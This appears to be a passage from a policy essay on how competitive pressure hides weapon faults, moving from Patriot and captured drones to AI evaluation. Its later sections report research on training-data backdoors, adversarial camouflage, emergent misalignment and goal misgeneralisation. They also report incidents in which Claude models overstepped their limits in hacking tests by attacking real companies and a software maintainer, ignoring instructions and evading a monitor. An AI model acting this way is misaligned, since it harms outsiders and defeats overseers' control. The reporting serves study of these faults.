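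A stronger objection is that no rival forced the Army to neglect identification, since it had 12 years between the two wars with Iraq to work on it. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Ding instead blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors work through fixed stages, and soldiers try the product near the end, when changing its design is expensive. This process could produce the same faults in peacetime, without pressure from a rival.

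Ding's account also explains a failure in Patriot's main job, hitting missiles. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. The fault was hidden in ordinary use, but it affected performance, so the neglect was not limited to safety.

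Competition with an enemy explains some of the Patriot's problems better than others. The threat of fast missiles gave the Army a good reason to automate the decision to fire, and fear of chemical warheads gave crews a reason to fire early. Here the pursuit of speed reduced controllability, as the claim predicts. But repairing Mode 4 would not have made Patriot slower at hitting missiles, and it would have reduced friendly-fire losses for the Army and the air forces alike. Their failure to repair it looks more like ordinary institutional neglect. Responsibility may also have been too widely shared, since an Army battery sends the Mode 4 query and another service's aircraft sends the reply.

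## Captured drones and the cost of anti-tamper protection

The Patriot's trouble with friendly aircraft caused harm while soldiers were operating the system. Other hidden weaknesses matter only after an enemy captures a missile or drone and can take it apart, copy it and look for ways to defeat it. Anti-tamper protection consists of hardware and software measures that slow this work. It adds nothing to a weapon's range or accuracy, and ordinary trials don't show whether it works. The multitask argument therefore implies that a hurried programme is likely to neglect it early.

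### How the protection works and who decides on it

Software encryption scrambles a weapon's instructions so that nobody can read them without deciphering them first. A thin opaque coating on a chip makes it hard to extract or dissect the chip without badly damaging it. A programme can use both, so that an enemy who gets through the coating still finds the data encrypted. The Pentagon aims to delay or deter a determined laboratory with these measures, which cannot stop one permanently.

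The Pentagon told the military services to start using anti-tamper techniques in a February 1999 memorandum. Under the process GAO described in 2004, the programme manager first decides whether the weapon contains any critical technology. Pentagon guidance called a technology critical if losing it to an enemy would make the weapon less effective in combat, shorten its useful life or significantly change the programme's direction. A manager who finds none only has to record that. Otherwise the manager decides whether and how to protect the technology, and records the decision in a classified annex to the programme's protection plan. The official who approves the programme's next phase must also approve the plan.

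Managers differed widely in which technologies they identified as critical. One listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another called a whole system one critical technology, and the agency split it into about 15. In one case, two services used the same technology but only one identified it as critical, so an enemy could have learned its secrets from the other service's unprotected version. Both services eventually protected it.

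One manager decided that a weapon needed no anti-tamper protection because none of its critical technologies was classified, although the policy also covered unclassified technology. The programme office estimated that US forces had already lost 30 of these systems in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported that foreigners were trying to reverse-engineer the technology. Few people could catch such a mistake, because the Air Force office in charge of the policy had two full-time staff and no organisation could see every programme's decisions.

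### A 10% increase without a budget

GAO interviewed officials from 17 programmes and studied six in depth. Most programmes treated anti-tamper protection as an added requirement and had no separate money for it. Protection added about $31 million, or 10%, to the cost of one upgrade, and officials worried that the service buying the most units could no longer afford as many as planned. A second programme needed another $56 million, also 10%, and its manager was waiting for extra funds before starting. A third expected to spend $87 million to protect two technologies, half of it on testing the protection, but only if the government approved the weapon for export.

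In a fourth programme, the contractor estimated that protection would cost $35 million. The programme office rejected some of the proposed techniques and signed a contract change worth $12.5 million. The contractor also estimated that protecting each unit built later would cost $3,372. Officials said the work had contributed to a six-month delay.

The cut from $35 million to $12.5 million looks like the erosion the claim predicts, but it is ambiguous. A contractor that sells protection has a reason to propose a lot of it, and GAO did not say which techniques the office turned down or whether they were worth having. A service that pays 10% more for each unit to protect it also gets fewer units.

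A protective coating created a clearer conflict between visible and hidden properties. It made one system malfunction, and the engineers found out only just before production because the coating team had not coordinated with the others. The programme office got a temporary waiver to run a development test without the coating, so the test could not show whether the weapon worked with its protection on. Another programme had similar trouble with a generic coating and asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor then developed a method that worked.

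Some of this expense came from starting late. Several of the programmes with large cost increases or delays were already in development or production when they first tried to add protection, and the policy itself was only a few years old. The pressure to hurry came from each programme's own cost and schedule targets, which many defence contracts reward, and no manager cited a foreign rival as the reason. Foreign competition did create the demand for this hidden protection, since the Pentagon adopted the policy out of fear that rivals would copy American weapons, but budget pressure then made programmes reluctant to pay for it.

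### The same problems in 2008, and the rules since

When GAO reviewed anti-tamper protection again in January 2008, the Pentagon had set up a website, an online course and a searchable list of critical technologies, but all five recommendations from 2004 were still open. Managers still decided for themselves what was critical, and the services could not agree on terminology. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technology as critical programme information, while the Navy used that label for software and a different one for hardware.

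Managers who did identify a critical technology then had to work out how much protection it needed, and four of the five programmes that had reached this stage could not tell. Intelligence agencies sometimes gave the same programme contradictory assessments of the threat. Some officials said that reviewers did not always ask about anti-tamper protection when a programme came up for approval. GAO wanted the Pentagon to issue direction for the whole department, but the Pentagon refused, saying that an update to another document would cover it.

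That direction came seven years later, when the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a formal directive, cancelled the 1999 memorandum. It applies to exports and to weapons that the military buys for urgent operational needs, and it requires people outside a programme to evaluate its protection. A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), bases the level of protection on the threat, the harm a loss would do, and how likely an enemy is to get hold of the item. The Air Force must also tell the official who approves a programme, in writing, whether the programme's anti-tamper plan is adequate, which should fix the problem of reviewers never asking.

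The rules are better on paper, but it is hard to tell how well they work because the techniques on any particular weapon are usually classified. Each service still has to pay for the protection from its own budget, and a later GAO summary listed anti-tamper among the programmes that needed more work.

### The RQ-170 that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iran announced it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan the week before. Unnamed American officials later told reporters that the drone had been spying on Iran for the CIA. Iranian television then showed a nearly intact aircraft.

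Iran has given more than one account of how it got the drone. State media first reported that the armed forces had shot it down, which is hard to reconcile with its condition. Officials then said that an electronic warfare unit had taken it over. An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor the most detailed version. He said the Iranians jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals indicating that it was at its home base, so it landed in Iran. He said the landing damaged the underside because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres, and that this was why Iran had covered that part on television.

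The method is possible in principle. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas used false signals to divert a small helicopter drone in a test in New Mexico. But that drone used the unencrypted civilian GPS signal. A military drone should use an encrypted signal, which is much harder to imitate. The engineer's account can be true only if the Sentinel fell back on the civilian signal or had some other weakness, and nobody outside Iran has shown that it did.

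American officials blamed a malfunction. This explanation is simpler and fits the loss of control that NATO reported, though an aircraft that fails at high altitude does not usually reach the ground in one piece. The drone's damaged underside doesn't settle the cause, which is still unknown, because any landing without wheels would do the same damage. Either way, the drone did not respond safely when its operators lost control, and neither self-destruction nor a return flight kept it out of Iranian hands.

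Iran certainly copied the RQ-170's shape. President Obama publicly asked for the aircraft back, according to Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026), but Iran instead announced that it had reverse-engineered the aircraft and unveiled drones that appeared to draw heavily on the design. The best outside evidence is from February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli officers said it was modelled on the RQ-170.

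What else Iran learned is much less clear. An Iranian general claimed in 2012 to have decoded the drone's data and recited dates from its maintenance history, and state television later broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, doubted the decoding. Copying the drone's outline does not show that Iran could reproduce its radar-absorbing materials, sensors or engine, and a stealth aircraft made with ordinary materials is much easier for radar to detect. Outsiders also don't know what anti-tamper protection the Sentinel had, so they can't say whether it worked. The case shows what is at stake in a capture, but it is poor evidence about competitive pressure because nothing public suggests that haste had weakened the protection.

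### LUCAS, a copy that Iran recovered

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has led to many more captures, and of cheaper drones. On 28 February US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the first combat use of the LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), a drone that flies into its target and explodes. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald, the LUCAS costs about $35,000, compared with at least $20 million for a Reaper, and the Pentagon had first shown it publicly only eight months earlier.

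The Arizona firm SpektreWorks designed LUCAS by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, as Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, openly described the capture: "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026)). Defence analysts believe the Shahed was in turn a copy of an Israeli drone, the Harpy.

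Within days, a LUCAS seems to have come down almost intact in Iraq. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reported that a video of a drone in the Iraqi desert was online by 2 March, and the military news site Sandboxx said local people appeared to have recovered it. OSMP, an online archive of munition images, has a picture dated 2 March of what its analysts identify as a LUCAS. They think a white square connected to the drone by a cable is an antenna for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

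The reports from Iran itself are weaker evidence. METIS's *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026) relays a story that Iranian fishermen had pulled a LUCAS from the Strait of Hormuz, but the site does not check its sources. In October the Iranian army said it had shot one down over the port of Bandar Abbas, and state television published a photograph of wreckage. The United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp reported the claim that day in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026).

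Iran has again claimed, as it did in 2011, to have captured American drones by taking control of them. In early November, *FOTOS* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, repeated Iran's statement that its forces had taken over two American drones and landed them undamaged. Later that month, Iranian security forces reported doing the same to a drone in the country's southeast (Press TV's *Iranian security forces capture intruding drone intact in Sistan and Baluchestan* (2026)). If these accounts are true, they matter more than recovered wreckage, because a military that can take over a drone in flight has defeated its security as well as its physical protection. So far the only sources are Iran and media sympathetic to it.

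Iran can learn little from a LUCAS airframe, because Iranian engineers designed the original. It could learn more from the American additions. During development, the Pentagon paired the drone with satellite links, and a start-up called Noda supplied software that lets one operator control several autonomous systems. OSMP's analysts add that LUCAS drones can communicate with each other over a network in flight.

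### The Dive-LD in the Strait of Hormuz

On 8 September Iran's Revolutionary Guards published pictures of a captured underwater drone, about 19 feet long, with a yellow tag and part of its name worn off its side. Naval News' *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* compared the photographs with Anduril's Dive-LD and found that the nose, flood holes and X-shaped rudders matched. The Dive-LD can dive to 6,000 metres and work for about ten days without returning to base. Anduril confirmed that it had lost one, but the two sides agree on little else about the incident.

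| | Iran's account | American account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Iran got it | A complex intelligence operation at dawn | It broke down more than a day earlier | Nothing that settles it |
| What it was | One of the most modern American submarines | An older model | Photographs match a Dive-LD |
| What it revealed | Advanced technology, navigation data and seabed intelligence | No sensitive data, no classified sonar or radar | None published |

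Iran's description of the contents comes from *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), an article by the state broadcaster Press TV, which had a strong incentive to exaggerate. Central Command, which had an incentive to play down the loss, told DefenseScoop through a spokesman that the drone had been drifting for more than a day (*U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). The phrase "older model" may also be misleading, because the Navy received its first Dive-LD only in April 2025.

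TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* takes the fact that nobody destroyed the drone before the Iranians lifted it out of the water as a sign that American forces had completely lost track of it. In 2022, by contrast, the Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter when an Iranian vessel tried to tow away a Saildrone, a small unmanned surface craft. Sailors can guard equipment if they know where it is and have a ship to spare, which becomes less likely as the number of drones grows.

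If the American account is right, this loss began as an ordinary reliability failure. Anduril had promoted the Dive-LD as "the most reliable and flexible" large vehicle of its type, but the Navy said the lost one had stopped working. Poor reliability can expose weak anti-tamper protection, because a vehicle that breaks down near an enemy coast may be captured.

### "An expected possibility"

Anduril replied that the Dive-LD is "attritable", a military term for equipment cheap enough to lose. According to Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, called it a mass-produced submarine for places too dangerous for people, "where capture is an expected possibility". He added that the captured vehicle had already served for thousands of hours. Central Command said the vehicle held nothing secret. Together, these statements amount to a case for spending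 little on anti-tamper protection.

The argument is reasonable as far as the hardware goes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Iranian engineers could certainly reverse-engineer the mechanical systems, but analysts did not expect Iran to gain a decisive advantage. Sandboxx also described the vessel as unlikely to reveal much advanced technology. Drones like this also spare crews the risk of capture.

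Costs that GAO recorded in 2004 give a rough idea of the price of protecting such systems. The table spreads the $12.5 million contract over different numbers of drones and adds $3,372 for each one. The figures come from a different, unnamed weapon and are not adjusted for two decades of inflation, so the table is reliable only in showing that the cost per drone falls as the number of drones rises.

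| Drone and approximate price | Number built | Protection per drone | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, $35,000 | 1,000 | $15,872 | 45% |
| LUCAS, $35,000 | 10,000 | $4,622 | 13% |
| Dive-LD, $2.5 million | 50 | $253,372 | 10% |
| Dive-LD, $2.5 million | 200 | $65,872 | 3% |

Protecting a small batch of LUCAS drones would cost nearly half as much as the drones themselves, and a commander might well prefer more drones. Mass production lowers that relative cost. The Pentagon planned in March to mass-produce LUCAS (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026)), and Anduril announced in 2024 that it would expand its capacity from 12 Dive-LDs a year to 200.

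Flying more drones also makes a capture almost certain. If each flight has a 1% chance of leaving a largely intact drone in enemy hands, the chance of losing at least one this way is 63% after 100 flights and over 99% after 500. One captured drone is enough for the enemy to examine whatever every copy has in common, so a military that expects to lose its drones should assume this will happen.

### If the drone carries a trained model

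The copies increasingly have software in common. Central Command's statement about the Dive-LD covered data, sonar and radar, but not the programs that let it navigate on its own for days. Clark said that the software has built-in defences, but it is not clear from the published accounts how good they are or whether the vehicle carried a trained AI model.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces by training on large amounts of data. Copying a captured engine takes a factory, materials and skilled workers, but the weights can be copied perfectly in seconds. A drone's price is therefore a poor guide to what its capture can give away, since a $35,000 airframe could carry a model that took millions of dollars and years of collected sensor data to train.

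Even if the enemy does not want to use the model in its own weapons, it can run a copy as often as it likes to search for a paint pattern or decoy that the model misidentifies. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer, and that the same altered pictures often fooled other networks too. A good record in random trials does not protect a drone from an enemy who has found such a weakness, and every drone with the same model would fail in the same way.

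Encryption helps, but the drone has to decrypt its model to use it, so the key or the decrypted weights must be on board while the model is running. Designers can make a drone erase both when it loses power or someone opens the case. A drone that drifts for a day with its computer still on is harder to protect. One Iranian embassy joked that the Dive-LD was "still blinking" when the Guards picked it up.

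There are good arguments that the model in a captured drone may be of little use to the enemy. Developers can replace a model much faster than an airframe, so a captured copy may soon be out of date, although a weakness can carry over if the new model resembles the old one. The model may be a lightly adapted version of one that anybody can download, in which case the enemy gains only the adaptation. The military can also keep its best model on a distant computer and send the drone instructions by satellite. Competition works against that last option because jamming cuts the link, and a drone that must keep hunting for its target under jamming needs a capable model on board. A more capable model visibly improves the drone's performance under jamming, but it also reveals more to the enemy if the drone is captured.

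The Pentagon's rules could handle this without much change. The 2015 definition of what deserves protection includes "software algorithms", and the instruction requires programmes to reassess what needs protecting as a weapon changes. For an attritable drone, exposure is about as high as it can be, so the protection it needs depends on how harmful the loss of its contents would be. An official could rightly judge that a LUCAS with simple guidance needs almost no protection, and then be wrong a year later because a software update installed a better model in the same airframe. As with the Predator's open video link, nothing in the drone's daily performance would prompt anyone to revisit the judgement. The military would know that it had lost a drone, but it might not find out what the enemy had learned until its other drones began to miss their targets.

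## What performance tests of AI models fail to show

The AI model in a captured drone can contain faults that its owner doesn't know about. Developers and buyers judge models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A high score is weak evidence of how a model will behave after somebody has tampered with its training, when its surroundings change, or when an operator tries to stop it. Researchers have built or found many models that did well on ordinary tasks but were vulnerable to misuse, had unstable goals or were hard to control. Nearly all were civilian models, so applying these findings to weapons is partly inference.

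### A backdoor from 250 documents

A large language model learns from billions of words, many of them from the public web, and nobody reads them all before training. Data poisoning means planting material in that text to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is the hardest such change to notice because it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. If so, larger models would be safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They worked at the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

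Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

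The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. In another experiment, they retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 model so that it complied with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared but still refused them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

A buyer's tests would almost certainly miss such a backdoor. If the trigger were a random string of eight letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

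The danger may be smaller than this result suggests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The result also may not extend to the leading models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and could not use the public web to do this to a target recogniser that an air force trains on its own photographs. But a military planning assistant built on a commercial language model would inherit whatever that model had learned.

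### Marines under a cardboard box

An enemy can also exploit a recognition system's blind spots without interfering with its training. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known military example. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot that could detect approaching people. Its engineers spent six days improving the software while US Marines walked around the robot. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

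The robot had learned to recognise people who walked normally, so six days of testing with people walking that way would have given it an excellent record. The story is an anecdote about a prototype, which Scharre heard from a DARPA official, but it is one of the few public accounts of a military system failing in this way.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) showed that a specially designed pattern covering a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector in aerial photographs. The purpose was military, since large aircraft are hard to hide under nets, but the detector was a research model.

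*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an institute that advises the Pentagon, found that many such attacks are impractical in the field because the attacker needs to know too much about the system. Ordinary deception is often cheaper and works better. This lowers the risk from special patterns, at least until an enemy captures a copy of the model. It does not lower the risk from simple tricks such as hiding in a cardboard box, which require no knowledge of the software.

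### The game agent that ran past the coin

A system can also go wrong without an enemy if it has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. The classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, jumps over obstacles and collects a coin. The agent, a program that learned by trial and error, earned a reward only for getting the coin.

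In every training level the coin sat at the far right, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent would have scored highly on a test that used new levels with the coin still at the far right.

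Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but designers would need to suspect that the coin's position matters to think of doing this. A drone that trained only in exercises where the enemy was north of a river might learn to attack whatever is north of the river, and its trainers would have no particular reason to expect this.

Shah and colleagues (2022), at Google's AI company DeepMind, later found the same fault elsewhere. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, although it lost points for every mistake.

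### Narrow retraining, broad effects

Developers often retrain a finished model on a few thousand examples of a specialised task, a step called fine-tuning. Armed forces that buy commercial models are likely to do the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them.

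The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original model. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same bad code but the user had requested it for teaching a security class. The cause was therefore probably the apparent intent of the examples rather than the code itself.

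In a variation especially relevant to acceptance tests, the researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. About half of its answers to the selected questions were bad with the trigger, and fewer than one in 1,000 were bad without it.

Other teams soon reproduced the effect, in one case in models with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it, so developers can repair the damage if they notice it.

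The retraining doesn't have to involve bad code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a version of the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 that its researchers deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged cheating on tasks. In a simulated exercise that it could not complete honestly, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs. Eight ordinary Claude models never did.

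### Claude models in other people's computers

Anthropic wrote that assessment because its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access. An outside firm had built the exercises, and a configuration error left the internet connected. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, as is usual in tests of hacking ability.

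Anthropic identified four incidents involving four models and seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into several outside systems after its own target shut down. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of the computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter that firm's database. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

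In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its view after showing each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a test of recognising such evidence, but this ability didn't determine what it did in the middle of a long task.

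A second group of incidents came to light at UK AISI, which at the time deliberately left internet access on. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

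A fault can look rare or common depending on the conditions, as the two groups of incidents show. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 test records and found six such runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs at AISI, about one in five. The technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog counts 19 cases in 122 attempts across all the models involved.

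The operators' mistakes are a strong alternative explanation. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its instructions also never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for armed forces, which may well want a model for cyberattacks with the public safeguards switched off.

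### Instructions that wore off

Researchers tested the models' controllability by replaying the incidents with changes, using simulated responses so that nothing reached a real computer.

In one replay, Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were open to attack. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, 55% of the time after one more turn, and 40% after three. A demonstration that checked only whether a machine obeyed an officer's order at once would therefore have overstated how well the order holds. If military systems behave the same way, the risk is greatest on long missions out of radio contact, when the operator's initial limits are many steps old.

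The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 took action against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero when the operator said so.

Sometimes the controls were at fault. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the test software's command for giving up did not work. It tried to quit seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine. When researchers gave the model a working way to quit, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

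Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the worst AISI case. A model on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and works from that. The researchers added up to 16 facts to Mythos 5's summary to show that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once the summary had about four of these facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, even with all 16 facts in the summary. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

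Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful, though rewording the question mostly closed the gap between answers and actions for three of them. A tester who relied on interviewing the models would have rated them much too highly.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer fake. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. In 12% it cited the year, 2026, which was correct.

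Such reasoning can also defeat monitoring. Anthropic uses a second AI model to check records afterwards for dangerous conduct. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-package incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

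### Which of this evidence is military

| Result | What researchers tested | Bearing on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Marines reached the robot unseen | DARPA prototype | Direct, but an anecdote |
| Patterns hid aircraft from a detector | Research model, aerial photographs | Military purpose, civilian software |
| 250 documents created a backdoor | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters | Inferred, for systems built on commercial models |
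| Agent ran past the coin | Video game agents | Inferred |
| Insecure code led to hostile answers | GPT-4o and other commercial models | Inferred, for models that armed forces retrain |
| Models ignored limits in hacking tests | Claude and OpenAI models | Inferred, closest for cyber operations |

The inference is strongest where the military would use the same kind of model in the same way. It is weak for a missile's guidance software, which takes no instructions in words and does not work on a task for 30 hours. Small, specialised models can still show goal misgeneralisation, as in the video game, and be fooled by disguises. I put much less weight on the hacking tests as evidence about drones, at least until drones carry general-purpose models.

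### Do better tests already find these faults?

There is a strong case that better tests are the cure, since researchers found every one of these faults by testing. Moving the coin exposes the game agent's real goal in minutes, and DARPA now funds teams to attack military AI before an enemy does. After its incident, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and five other models tried at least once. AISI now has a repeatable test for a fault it first discovered through stray network traffic.

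Anthropic now runs similar exercises as a standard part of its checks before release. Its earlier checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes another AISI exercise, which tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case. That result is reassuring about such sabotage, but it does not show whether a model would attack a stranger's software project.

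Even tests for the same fault can give different results. The table compares AISI's measure with Anthropic's, which counted any severely harmful action, including creating a fake identity.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

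Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and the AI model running its test tried to provoke bad behaviour. An official who saw only one column could reach the opposite conclusion from one who saw only the other. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be up to 1%. Those runs also covered only 100 different exercises. Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a lower rate in testing may overstate how much safer a newer model is in use.

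Judging by their stated reasons, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might score worse without those obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues could see this difference only because they had the models' full reasoning, which ordinary buyers do not get.

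Better tests find the kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of. They are therefore most useful after the first incident, and an enemy looking for a new kind of fault keeps the advantage. Backdoors are the hardest case, because even a tester who suspects one has to guess the trigger or find another way to detect it.

### Commercial rivalry and the training process

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but none of these experiments shows a developer dropping a safety check to keep up with a rival. Anthropic's account suggests ignorance and some neglect. The company had seen milder versions of the fault, including a model that reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation, but it hadn't tracked this kind of reasoning closely. People likewise saw early warnings about MCAS and the Patriot but did not treat them as urgent.

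The multitask argument may apply more directly to training. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which is easy to score, whereas respect for unstated limits is hard to score. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They had no access to the training records, so this is a hypothesis. Anthropic, which has the records, found mild forms of such reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of its recent models' training episodes. The rate did not rise during training, although it should have if the rewards encouraged such reasoning.

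The link between capability and this fault also varies by company. In AISI's exercises, the rate of attempted attacks rose as OpenAI's models became more capable, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate jumped from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to almost nothing in its next three models. Anthropic thinks better training environments, with fewer chances to cheat, explain much of the improvement. If it is right, a developer in a competitive market can fix a hidden fault without giving up visible performance, once an embarrassing incident has given it a reason to.

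## The Pentagon's push for faster AI, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has come close to announcing that it will put speed ahead of safety in AI. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). In it, he told senior officials and commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026).

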